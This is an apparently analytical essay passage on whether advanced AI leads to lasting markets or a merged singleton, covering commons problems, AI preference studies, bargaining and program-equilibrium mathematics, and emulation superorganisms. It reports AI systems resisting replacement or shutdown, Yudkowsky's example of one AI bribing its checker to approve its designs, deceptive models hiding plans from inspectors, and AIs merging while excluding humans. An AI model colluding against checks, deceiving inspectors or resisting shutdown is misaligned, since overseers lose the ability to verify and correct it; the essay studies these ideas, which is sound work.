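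The Institute also mentions looser arrangements that were closer to multipolar, such as the Holy Roman Empire and the Peloponnesian League of ancient Greece. Their records are less encouraging, since much of the Thirty Years' War took place inside the Empire and the League fought a long war against Athens. Even the US Constitution protected slavery for more than seventy years, because enslaved people were not among the parties whose power it balanced.

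Besides these analogies, the Institute's case against a designed ruler rests on the risk that rivals would strike first and its expectation that powerful positions will attract people who want power. Its comparison of an AI ruler with Soviet central planning is weaker because, as Bayesian Investor observes, companies can give all their employees shares, and with them a common interest in profit, without planning their work more centrally. He also rejects the book's view that any takeover by a single power must be prevented "at all costs". He would rather live under an AI dictator with a human tyrant's goals than see humanity die out. The Institute's preference is easy to accept if the realistic alternative to a ruler is peaceful trade, but much harder to accept if it is a high chance of extinction.

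### A cheap vaccine and a ruined fishery

A vaccine can fit the argument almost perfectly. Suppose a firm can make one for $2 a dose and sells it for $5, and a typical buyer would have paid $40. Each such sale leaves the buyer $35 better off and gives the firm $3 toward its research costs. Other people benefit too, because vaccinated people infect fewer of them. Virologists, glassmakers and lorry drivers all contribute, and none of them could have produced the vaccine alone.

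The market still sells too few doses. A woman might value the vaccine at only $4, while her vaccination is worth another $10 to her neighbours. At $5 she doesn't buy it, though the total benefit is $14 and the dose costs $2 to make. If AI assistants made negotiation very easy, as the Foresight Institute hopes, the neighbours could contribute the missing dollar or a little more, and everyone would gain. The firm may also need a patent to stop rivals from copying the vaccine and driving the price down to $2, and courts enforce patents by coercion.

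Suppose ten people fish in a lake that holds at most 1,000 tonnes of fish. After each season, the remaining fish increase by a quarter, up to that limit. If each person catches 20 tonnes, 800 tonnes remain and grow back to 1,000, so they can catch 200 tonnes between them every season. If one of them catches 30 tonnes instead, the lake will have 12.5 tonnes less next season. If all ten share that loss equally, he loses only 1.25 tonnes, but he has already gained 10.

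They all have the same incentive. If each catches 30 tonnes, the fish are gone in the fifth season, after a total catch of about 1,480 tonnes. With restraint, they would have passed that total in the eighth season and could have kept fishing indefinitely. Yet nobody has forced or cheated anyone, and every sale of fish, loan for a boat and job on board can benefit both parties. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* warns that competition could lead individually rational AI agents to exhaust shared resources in the same way.

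More intelligence of the kind the box test measures can make matters worse. If better sonar lets each person catch 60 tonnes, the fish are gone in the second season. The market has become better at catching fish, which is what customers pay it to do.

The book has an answer for some cases like this. Duettmann describes communities in the Swiss canton of Valais where everyone may take water from common streams in return for a few days of maintenance work each year. The ten could make a similar agreement, with each promising to catch only 20 tonnes as long as the other nine did the same. AI agents with source code that others can inspect could make the agreement easier to trust. But Duettmann notes that the Swiss communities are small and that mountains keep outsiders away. On an open lake, a newcomer outside the agreement can catch whatever the ten leave. They could stop him without force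 if almost every buyer refused to buy his fish. Otherwise, somebody needs the power to keep him off the lake.

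## Whether values and owners stay plural

The ten people on the lake come into conflict because each wants to catch more fish. If they had only wanted the lake to keep producing fish, whoever caught them, they would have had little to fight over. The case for lasting markets assumes many parties who want different things, and "more fish for me" counts as a different goal for each person who has it, even though they would all describe it in the same words.

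### Three kinds of plurality

Parties can have different values, as when one wants to prove theorems and another to restore coral reefs. They can have similar values but separate property, like two charities that both want to end malaria. They can also have self-regarding goals, which refer to the party itself or to someone connected with it.

Replacing every "I" and "my" with a name shows whether two parties' goals are self-regarding. If two AI systems each want "my owner to be rich", one wants Alice to be rich and the other wants Bob to be rich, so they conflict although their goals have the same form. Two that want malaria to end still want the same state of the world. A second test is whether one AI would hand all its resources to the other if the other were equally capable and they agreed about the facts. An AI that only wants malaria to end would not object, but Alice's AI would.

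The seller in the earlier compute example would have given the 30 units away if both owners had cared only about the total value of the two projects. If each party wants its own owner to be rich, the seller will insist on payment, even if buyer and seller are copies of one AI. Self-regarding goals can sustain a market among otherwise identical parties.

Separate property is much less durable when the owners share a goal. Two charities with the same goal, for example, would merge unless they mistrusted each other or disagreed about the facts.

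Goals can also sound alike and still conflict. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who agree that worship is important but worship different deities. Annie and Bob want the same resources for incompatible purposes, so each probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with the other. Different values can stop parties from merging, but they don't guarantee much to trade.

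### People, specialists and copies

The most obvious source of plurality is that there are billions of people with separate goals, and AI systems that faithfully serve them take on those goals. Forethought, a research organisation, points out that people care much more about not starving than about people in general not starving. Two people could agree on every question in ethics and still each have this preference.

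Once people are wealthy enough to have nearly everything they want for themselves, even a slight wish to do good could direct most of their spending. Forethought takes this argument seriously but doesn't find it conclusive. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent real return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit, such as wanting another thousand years of bliss or a bigger galactic art installation than a rival has.

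This source of plurality lasts only as long as people own something and the AI systems really work for them. The Foresight Institute proposes another that doesn't depend on people. It argues that specialisation divides goals as well as knowledge, and that goals an agent pursues as a means to something else (instrumental goals) can become goals it cares about for their own sake (felt goals). Evolution favoured parents who looked after their children because those children survived to reproduce, but parents love their children for their own sake. The Institute sees no reason why the instrumental goals of specialised AI systems shouldn't change in the same way, and each new felt goal would create further instrumental ones.

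One reason to doubt this is that the owner of a specialised AI may be able to retrain it or restore an earlier version, whereas evolution could not correct a parent who had come to care about the wrong thing. But AI systems do seem to pick up preferences that nobody intended. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 language models pairs of tasks and made them start on whichever they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. Training often rewards models for doing tedious work, so it doesn't easily explain this preference. However, the preference was common among models from different companies, and felt goals make values more varied only if different systems acquire different goals.

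It could still add self-regarding goals. The Institute cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's suggestion that almost any advanced intelligence will want to continue existing and acquire resources, since both are useful for most purposes. An AI that wants to survive only to end malaria should accept being replaced by a better one. If it came to want survival for its own sake, it would have a reason to resist replacement, and so would every other AI with the same desire, including its own copies.

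Copies' values might also diverge as they do different work. The closest evidence comes from *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), which put the same questions to five models in five settings, including a news article, a school essay and a Reddit post, and collected more than 1.2 million choices. One experiment used 50 outcomes to calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another. The median change in these rates between settings was a factor of 2.47, so a rate of 10 to 1 in an essay might be about 25 to 1 in a news article. The broad ranking of outcomes across categories held steady.

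This isn't drift in the full sense, because a model that returned to the essay would presumably return to its old answers. Copies would diverge permanently only if memory or further training changed what they carried from one task to the next. Capable systems may try to prevent such changes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank futures in which their own preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the more it disfavoured reversals of its strong preferences. The paper found no sign that current models actively resist such changes, but an AI that did resist would preserve whatever differences or similarities already existed.

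### Convergence through reflection

People who disagree about values often disagree about facts too. Two people may argue over euthanasia because they expect different consequences from legalizing it. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and, if there are moral truths, might find them. Values could then converge without coercion.

Forethought considers values unlikely to converge far. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any goal. With enough technology, someone who values only pleasure could turn life into an undifferentiated state of bliss, which would be worth little to someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying one's preferences. Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk in slightly different directions will still be close together after 10 metres but far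 apart after 100 miles. People who can redesign their own minds might move much further from their starting values, and so from each other.

Moral truth wouldn't necessarily make people's values converge. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning claims that would require large sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth without changing their behavior, as many people do who believe they ought to give more to charity. If there is no moral truth, there is no common answer for reflection to lead people to. Even two people who want to maximize pleasure could still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

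These arguments are persuasive against exact agreement. Forethought is mainly interested in exact agreement because it thinks only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible. A shared economy may need much less agreement. Citizens who disagree about the best life still pay for the same roads. The remaining differences would matter most if each party wanted to convert as much of the universe as possible into its own favourite thing, since each might then find the other's favourite almost worthless, even if the two differed only slightly.

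Trade can also bring values closer together. Forethought suggests that globalization may have rewarded conformity because conformity makes war less likely and commerce easier. It also gives an example of political pressure to conform. The Mormon Church had endorsed polygamy, but in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Commercial pressure to conform could leave a market with as many owners as before but fewer kinds of values.

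### Compromise between values that stay different

Where values don't converge, Forethought puts more hope in trade. If most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a minority wants the greatest possible total wellbeing, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Parties could also trade because they differ in preferred location, patience, or willingness to take risks. Sometimes the same resources can serve two views. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

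Such bargains become much harder if every party's satisfaction rises in proportion to its resources and none cares whether a benefit comes sooner or later. Then no party has a want that the others could satisfy with few resources, and each may do about as well by keeping what it has.

Different values also make threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. Bob is worse off whether he pays or not. Forethought warns that threats could destroy much of the value of a world with many bargaining parties, and doubts that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them. Some parties might prefer to merge their values by contract, which would end the bargaining but also their separate ownership.

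### Whether today's models want the same things

A few AI models may end up advising nearly everyone. As with the thousand firms that run copies of one model, this would threaten plurality only if the models had shared preferences of their own that influenced their work.

Mazeika and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that models' preferences are becoming more alike. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They treated the value a model places on an outcome x as a bell curve with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², which gives the probability that it chooses x over y:

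P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x about 84 percent of the time. Fitting this formula to the choices produced a list of values for each model. The lists were more similar among models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge. The suspected cause is that companies train their models on overlapping data.

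The self-regarding-goal test shows how two models can rate outcomes alike without sharing a goal. One of the outcomes was "You receive a pet parrot". If two models rate it equally highly, each wants to own a parrot itself, possibly the same one. Another outcome, that AIs gain the legal right to own property, is the same whichever model answers. Comparing the models' ratings doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of agreement. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was also found to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A rival that valued its own wellbeing just as highly would look very similar in the data, but the two might compete for the same computers.

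The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* comes closer to measuring shared goals because it tests how models choose between parties other than themselves. It covers people, companies and countries, and one of its measures is whose influence a model would prefer to see grow. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, describes the dashboard as finding that models "rank the world nearly identically". If several AI systems preferred that the same people gain influence, and acted on it, they would be pursuing the same state of the world.

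Whether they would act on it is much less certain. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examines a "utility-behavior gap" and warns that models may not act on their measured values. Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by making models start the tasks they chose. They then ranked types of task by each model's preferences and compared the rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 for ten types of question, but only about 0.5 to 0.6 for work from nine sectors of the economy, and a few pairs were near zero or slightly negative. Even models with identical rankings could be rivals, just as two plumbers who both hate crawling under houses may compete for the easier jobs.

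Other experiments compared what models write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how similar they were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same Chinese company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

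These figures are weaker evidence of convergence than they appear. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed many of the same answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that two answers to one request typically had a similarity of about 0.7 even when they expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 roughly two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. But neither team measured how much people's answers to the same requests vary.

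Parikh used a simpler method that needs no similarity score. He asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, up to eight times each, and counted exact matches. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers to a request for a tree, and "serendipity" made up 46 percent of the answers to a request for any word. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of the total. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which he had human data. This is strong evidence that models have similar habits, but naming a tree involves no tradeoff and doesn't commit a model to anything.

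Similar output can come from similar training, from the request itself, or from a shared goal. Two lawyers from the same law school may write nearly identical letters for a husband and wife who are fighting over a house. Simple instructions can also change the output. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. It would be better evidence of a shared goal if a model sacrificed its own principal's interests to help a rival's model advance a cause both models shared.

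Not all the findings point toward convergence. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had models generate a population's preferences for travel from US airports. Models from different families gave quite different distributions, as did larger and smaller models from the same family. The models were guessing what travellers prefer, so the results tell us little about the models' own preferences, but they do show that shared training methods needn't make every judgement alike.

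### Concentrated ownership and lock-in

The number of owners can shrink without anyone's values changing. If a handful of people acquired most of the world's AI systems, those systems would serve that handful, however varied everyone else's wishes remained. Forethought counts such concentration as an obstacle to moral trade, because a small group is less likely to include someone with the right values. Two owners can still trade with each other, unless one buys out or defeats the other and becomes the sole owner.

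The Foresight Institute acknowledges that today's large technology companies benefit from economies of scale in collecting data, but it hopes encryption can help smaller owners stay independent. Suppose Alice has an AI model and Bob has useful data. Under a method the researcher Andrew Trask proposes, Alice encrypts her model before Bob trains it on his data. She gets a better model without seeing the data, and he never gets a copy of the model that he can use by himself. They can therefore cooperate without either one buying out the other. The Institute concedes that such methods are still too expensive for large-scale use. They would also not redistribute the computers or money that a few owners already control.

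Whoever holds power may try to make an arrangement permanent. Such lock-in, often described as a danger to plurality, could threaten or protect it depending on what is made permanent. A dictator or an AI could fix a single set of values for all time, but founders could also lock in property rights that protect millions of owners with different values. They could even lock in majority rule, though Forethought notes that a majority might then ban things that matter little to it but a great deal to a minority.

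The timing of a settlement also matters. People who bargain while they are still fairly poor by future standards may be content with a comfortable life, which would take a tiny share of the resources in space. If they wait until everyone is comfortable, each additional galaxy may be worth about as much to them as the last, and they will be much harder to satisfy. An early settlement could therefore be easier to reach, but people would have had less time to find out what they want.

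## Separate AI systems merging their goals by agreement

Owners in a market could agree to a goal merger, in which one AI manages everything for all of them. The market would then no longer have separate owners, even if their values had never converged and none had conquered another.

In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai compared the choice between trading and merging for AI systems to the same choice for companies. Companies that trade must bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, which arise because employees have their own interests. Two AI systems could instead build a third to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions and transfer all their assets to it. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai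 concluded that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

Yudkowsky (2022) uses similar reasoning in *AGI Ruin* to argue against plans to have AI systems check one another. In his example, an AI that secretly wants paperclips has to check the designs of one that secretly wants staples. Even if the designer doesn't know what the checker wants, it can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has good reason to approve them. Yudkowsky thinks any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can "probably behave as a single agent".

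Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a looser union, in which competing superintelligent powers could sign a treaty to avoid wars and arms races, settle space at the best pace for everyone, and delay new kinds of machine intelligence until somebody has vetted them. The signatories could keep their own goals and continue trading, whereas Dai's merger would end the trade.

### A bargain to avoid a fight

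Suppose two AI systems claim the same resources. A fight would destroy 20 percent of the resources and leave the rest to the winner, and the first system would win with probability 0.6. Each system values a share x of the original resources at √x.

If they fight, the first agent's expected value is 0.6 × √0.8, or 0.537, the same value it would get from a guaranteed share of 28.8 percent. The second agent's expected value is 0.4 × √0.8, or 0.358, which is equivalent to a guaranteed 12.8 percent. Both therefore prefer any split that gives the first agent between about 29 and 87 percent to fighting.

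This range is wide because the agents dislike risk as well as waste. If they valued resources in proportion to the amount, the first would accept no less than 48 percent and the second no less than 32 percent. The range would shrink to 20 percentage points, the share that a fight destroys.

*freeing thucydides*, an essay on how AI could end great-power rivalry, applies the political scientist James Fearon's version of this reasoning. There is almost always an agreement that both sides would prefer to war. Even two agents that each need everything could hold a 60–40 lottery for the undamaged resources. The exception is agents that want each other to lose, because they don't count the other side's losses as waste.

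### The weighted sum and Harsanyi's theorem

If the two agents merge, the new AI needs an objective. With a weight of w on the first agent, it chooses x to maximize

w√x + (1 − w)√(1 − x).

The best split satisfies x/(1 − x) = (w/(1 − w))². With w = 0.55, about 60 percent of the resources go to the first agent's values. This split is worth 0.774 to the first agent and 0.633 to the second, well above what each expects from a fight.

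Any weight between about 0.39 and 0.72 would also leave both agents better off than fighting, so they have to negotiate which one to use. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. Here that gives the first agent about 59 percent, which corresponds to a weight just under 0.55.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi explains why the objective is a weighted sum. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states it for an agent that acts for several principals with the same beliefs. The agent's policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the principals' utilities. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy would help one principal without hurting another.

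In the proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are the two principals' expected utilities. The agent can choose between two policies at random, so it can reach every point on the line between them. The reachable points therefore form a region with no dents. Through any point on the outer edge, we can draw a straight line with the whole region on one side, and its slope gives the weights. In the example, the outer edge is a quarter circle, and a weight of 0.55 corresponds to one point on it.

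The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. Even an agreement that gives one party almost everything maximizes some weighted sum. The weights also don't measure how much each party matters, since doubling the scale of one party's utilities and halving its weight relative to the other's changes no decision.

The weighted sum also works poorly if each agent values resources in direct proportion to how much it gets. With both agents' utilities on a common scale, maximizing the sum gives everything to the agent with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every split scores the same, so the agents would have to specify the split separately in the agreement.

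### Programs that read each other's code

Agents also need a reason to keep an agreement. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players score 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the other player scores 0. Each player therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it acts. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes his central idea, program equilibrium, as a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by substituting a different one.

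The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, each gets 2, and a player who switches to anything else gets at most 1. But adding even a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect on each other.

Programs can avoid this fragility by proving how each other will behave. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No defector can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum length is large enough. Each must prove that the other will find a proof, which seems circular, but a result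 in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both succeed. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), the different proof-based programs in this literature also cooperate with each other.

Another method is for a program to simulate its opponent before acting. With a small probability ε, it acts without simulating, so that the chain of simulations within simulations can end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out a difficulty with more than two players. If ε is 0.1, each simulation in a two-player game starts 0.9 further simulations on average, so the chain eventually ends. With three players, each starts 1.8 on average, and the expected number of simulations grows without limit.

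All these results concern small formal programs rather than language models. Duclaux and colleagues came somewhat closer to real conditions by giving programs only partial information about their opponents. With more transparency, equilibria could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged when successful programs spread.

Code that others can read makes promises credible, but it doesn't determine which deal the agents reach, and mutual defection is still a program equilibrium. In the conflict bargain, the first agent might submit a program that fights unless it gets 80 percent, and the second a program that fights unless it gets 50 percent. They would then fight even if each could read the other's program perfectly, because their demands add up to more than 100 percent.

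*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that cooperation means selecting a good equilibrium from many, and that more capable agents won't necessarily do this. The paper is about AI trained as if the rest of the world didn't respond to it. AI systems with long experience of bargaining might do better, but Yudkowsky's claim requires them to agree on a deal as well as enforce it.

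### Verifying the merged AI

Dai thought that checking a newly built AI would be much easier than proving what code an existing one runs. But a neural network's behaviour depends on a huge number of learned parameters, which Yudkowsky calls "giant inscrutable matrices" in his list. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger commented on the list that even perfect inspection tools can't establish that a model is safe without access to its training, because a deceptive model could use cryptography to hide its plans. He added that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given property.

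The second limit is less serious than it sounds because, as Hubinger notes, inspectors might still find a feature of the mechanism that guarantees the behaviour. The parties could therefore agree to build only designs that allow this check. The first limit even supports Dai's view, because parties that build a new AI together can watch its training from the start.

*freeing thucydides* suggests that AI systems could jointly train a successor and hold the parameters of existing systems in joint custody. One party could still sabotage the training, and the parties would also have to verify their verification methods. But they don't need certainty. The first agent should still prefer merging to fighting if there is less than about a 31 percent chance that the merged AI will secretly serve only the second agent and leave the first with nothing.

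Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals, with a trusted third party to check the result. Groups of them could unite until only two remained, with no third party left to check them.

### Private information

Fearon's other explanation for war is that states conceal and misrepresent what they know. Suppose the second agent may have a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8. With the weapon, it would refuse any share below about 51 percent. The first agent could offer that much to avoid a fight, which would leave it with a value of about 0.70. Or it could offer 13 percent and fight if the second agent refused. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that the weapon exists, the low offer is worth about 0.75, so it will risk a fight that both want to avoid. The second agent might not be able to prove that it has the weapon without revealing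 how to counter it.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects information failures between AI systems and people because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. AI systems may have some of the same trouble with one another.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can make some losses unavoidable. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of a good, and neither is sure that the buyer's is higher. Without a subsidy, no rule for voluntary trade can ensure that they trade in exactly the cases where both could gain, because each has a reason to misstate their valuation. If both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible rule achieves only about 84 percent of the potential gains.

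The theorem doesn't apply to the secret weapon example, because the second agent would accept 51 percent whether or not it had the weapon. It applies to agreements in which the parties can't be sure there is anything to gain, including much ordinary trade. It is therefore a weak argument for markets over mergers, since traders face the problem repeatedly, while merging parties face it mainly when they set the weights. The theorem also assumes that neither side can check the other's claims, but AI systems might build a program that inspects both sides' secrets, reveals only the resulting split, and then deletes itself.

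### Different beliefs and second thoughts

Harsanyi's theorem requires the parties to agree about the facts. Critch and Russell show what can happen when they disagree, using the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. An even split gives each 20. But each expects 27 if the robot promises to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. No robot that gives their utilities fixed weights can offer both an expected 27.

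Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal agent has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party's original beliefs gave to what the agent has observed. The agreement is in effect a bet on whose beliefs will better predict those observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's.

Such bets can be large. Suppose the AI that merges the two agents' goals will run an experiment, and the first agent thinks it will succeed with probability 0.8, while the second thinks 0.4. With starting weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the first agent's share rises to about 86 percent if the experiment succeeds and falls to about 14 percent if it fails. Before the experiment, both agents prefer this arrangement to a fixed 60–40 split.

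Critch and Russell warn that the parties must still be willing to uphold the agreement after its bets are settled. Here, if the experiment failed and the first agent still had its forces, it would rather fight, which is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 29 percent, than accept the agreement's 14 percent. Parties that can still fight therefore have to limit their bets. The same difficulty arises when one side grows stronger, because it can't easily bind its later self to a deal it made while it was weak. *freeing thucydides* credits the political scientist Robert Powell with the point that such commitment problems cause wars.

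Disagreement can also prevent a deal. If each agent is more than about 79 percent sure that it would win the fight, no split satisfies both. Each might revise its estimate after learning how confident the other is. Critch and Russell assume that this has already happened, so that each agent knows what the other believes and sees no reason to change its own mind. Without that assumption, an agent might accept a bet from one that knows more.

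### Parties without a weight

A merger needs consent only from those who could otherwise obstruct it. Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He expects the 20 to cooperate with each other but not with people, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. A weak party can also demand little in the conflict bargain. An agent with a 1 percent chance of winning the fight would settle for less than 0.01 percent of the resources.

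Hanson hoped people could live comfortably off their property if AI systems used the same laws among themselves as with people. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AI systems able to merge would need no laws to keep the peace among themselves. Any protection for people would then have to come from the merged objective or from someone able to enforce that protection.

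Dai also thought that an AI which lets people shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with one that doesn't. This would protect people's control but could leave the AI systems they control at a disadvantage. People could also arrange the merger themselves. Critch and Russell hoped that rival nations would share one AI rather than race to build separate ones, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* suggests helping AI developers agree to build a joint system. Those left out could fare just as badly, and *freeing thucydides* warns that the leaders of major powers might use such an agreement to expropriate everybody else.

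### Merger or long-term contracts

The conflict bargain shows that an agreement is better than a fight, but not that a merger is better than other agreements. The two agents could instead divide the resources 60–40, keep separate ownership and trade afterwards. If they could also write enforceable contracts for every contingency, trade from suitable starting shares could generally do as well as the merged AI. A merger is therefore attractive only where the agents can't write or enforce such contracts.

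A contract cannot cover every contingency, so its parties have to negotiate again when something unexpected happens, whereas a merged objective still ranks the options. A merger also leaves no separate party with the means to back out after losing a bet or falling behind. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that wealth and capital ownership become meaningless in a singleton world. This is right for a complete merger, though shadow prices would remain.

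The disadvantage of merging is that each party gives up its fallback. An owner whose contracts work badly can stop dealing and keep what it has, but if a merged objective is faulty, each party loses everything. Suppose the alternative to merging is a peace that preserves the 60–40 split but loses 5 percent of all resources to guards, courts and failed deals. Merging is then worthwhile only if the risk of losing everything is below about 2.5 percent, whereas the first agent would accept a risk of up to 31 percent to avoid a fight.

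Better verification would make merging safer, but it would also make contracts easier to make, because agents that can read each other's code can bind themselves to particular promises. The case for merging is strongest when parties can verify a system they build together but not the systems they already have. Even then, they might hand over only their weapons. *freeing thucydides* predicts that small agreements will grow until everyone has permanently given up the means to fight. Such a settlement would remove the most destructive kind of conflict without requiring the parties to merge their goals or stop trading.

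## Copies with shared goals and the size of organizations

Copies of one AI system can start with the same goals, so they may not have to negotiate before they merge, as systems with different goals do. A company staffed by such copies might have no employees who shirk, hide information or compete for promotion, and it could perhaps grow far larger than any company of people. How much larger depends on what stops companies from growing now.

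### When a firm stops growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. A worker who moves between departments usually does so because a manager told him to, not because prices changed. Coase's explanation was that using prices has a cost, because buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each deal. A long-term contract saves some of this effort, but the buyer often can't say in advance exactly what she will need. An employment contract avoids this problem by setting only the limits of what the employer may tell the worker to do and leaving the details for later.

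Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't carry on all production. Each additional transaction may cost more to organize than the last, and a manager with more to oversee may make worse use of resources. Some people would also rather run a small business than a department of a large one, so a large firm has to pay more to attract them. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organize.

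Suppose that every market transaction costs 5, and that organizing the nth transaction inside a firm costs 1 + 0.02n. The hundredth costs 3, so it is worth bringing inside. The two-hundredth costs 5, the same as on the market, so the firm stops growing there. By then it has spent about 600 on transactions that would have cost 1,000 on the market, a saving of about 400. If shared goals cut 0.02n to 0.002n, the firm grows to 2,000 transactions and saves about 4,000.

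But the technology that makes a firm easier to run may also make markets easier to use. Coase observed that the telephone would make firms smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets more than it reduced the cost of organizing. AI agents that find suppliers and write contracts could have the same effect. If they cut the cost of a market transaction from 5 to 1.4, the firm with shared goals would stop at 200 again.

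### Copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered an extreme form of shared goals among workers that are brain emulations. A superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Shulman argued that superorganisms would outcompete emulations that put their own survival first.

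One advantage is that a superorganism's members could always work at their best. People are less productive when they are tired, bored or distracted. A superorganism could save an emulation at its peak, run a copy for each short task, then delete the copy and give its computing power to a fresh one. For a longer job, it could save a new version once the emulation had learned what the job required. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Emulations that cared about their own survival would prefer to escape.

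Shulman expected even more from experiments. A superorganism could put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of training, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs or brain surgery, although most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. The experimenter would have to cover the cost of this work, but if improved emulations copied themselves without limit, wages would fall to subsistence and it would earn little. A software company would rely on patents and copyright to prevent that, but a superorganism could avoid making too many copies of its improved members.

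Only some of these advantages favour size. A small firm could run its workers at their peak as easily as a large one, so this advantage is a reason to employ willing copies but not to employ more of them. An experiment with a million copies costs the same whether ten workers or ten million use the results, so it favours a large organization, or a specialist that sells training to small ones.

Some people might well agree to be copied on these terms. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. On a similar view, deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy saved the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. The superorganism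 needs few such people, because one willing person could supply any number of copies.

It also has to keep the copies loyal. It could test them in staged situations, inspect their software, and delete each one before experience changed its values. Copies with reliably identical motives could then cooperate even without a law requiring it.

This ability leads from large organizations toward a singleton. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with fresh copies of one saved state, perhaps one copy for every resident. Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams. The teams would send only short, public messages and would regularly return to their saved states, so they couldn't carry military secrets home. More superorganisms could join until the arrangement covered the world. Shulman thought such a system could uphold a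 liberal constitution or create a permanent tyranny.
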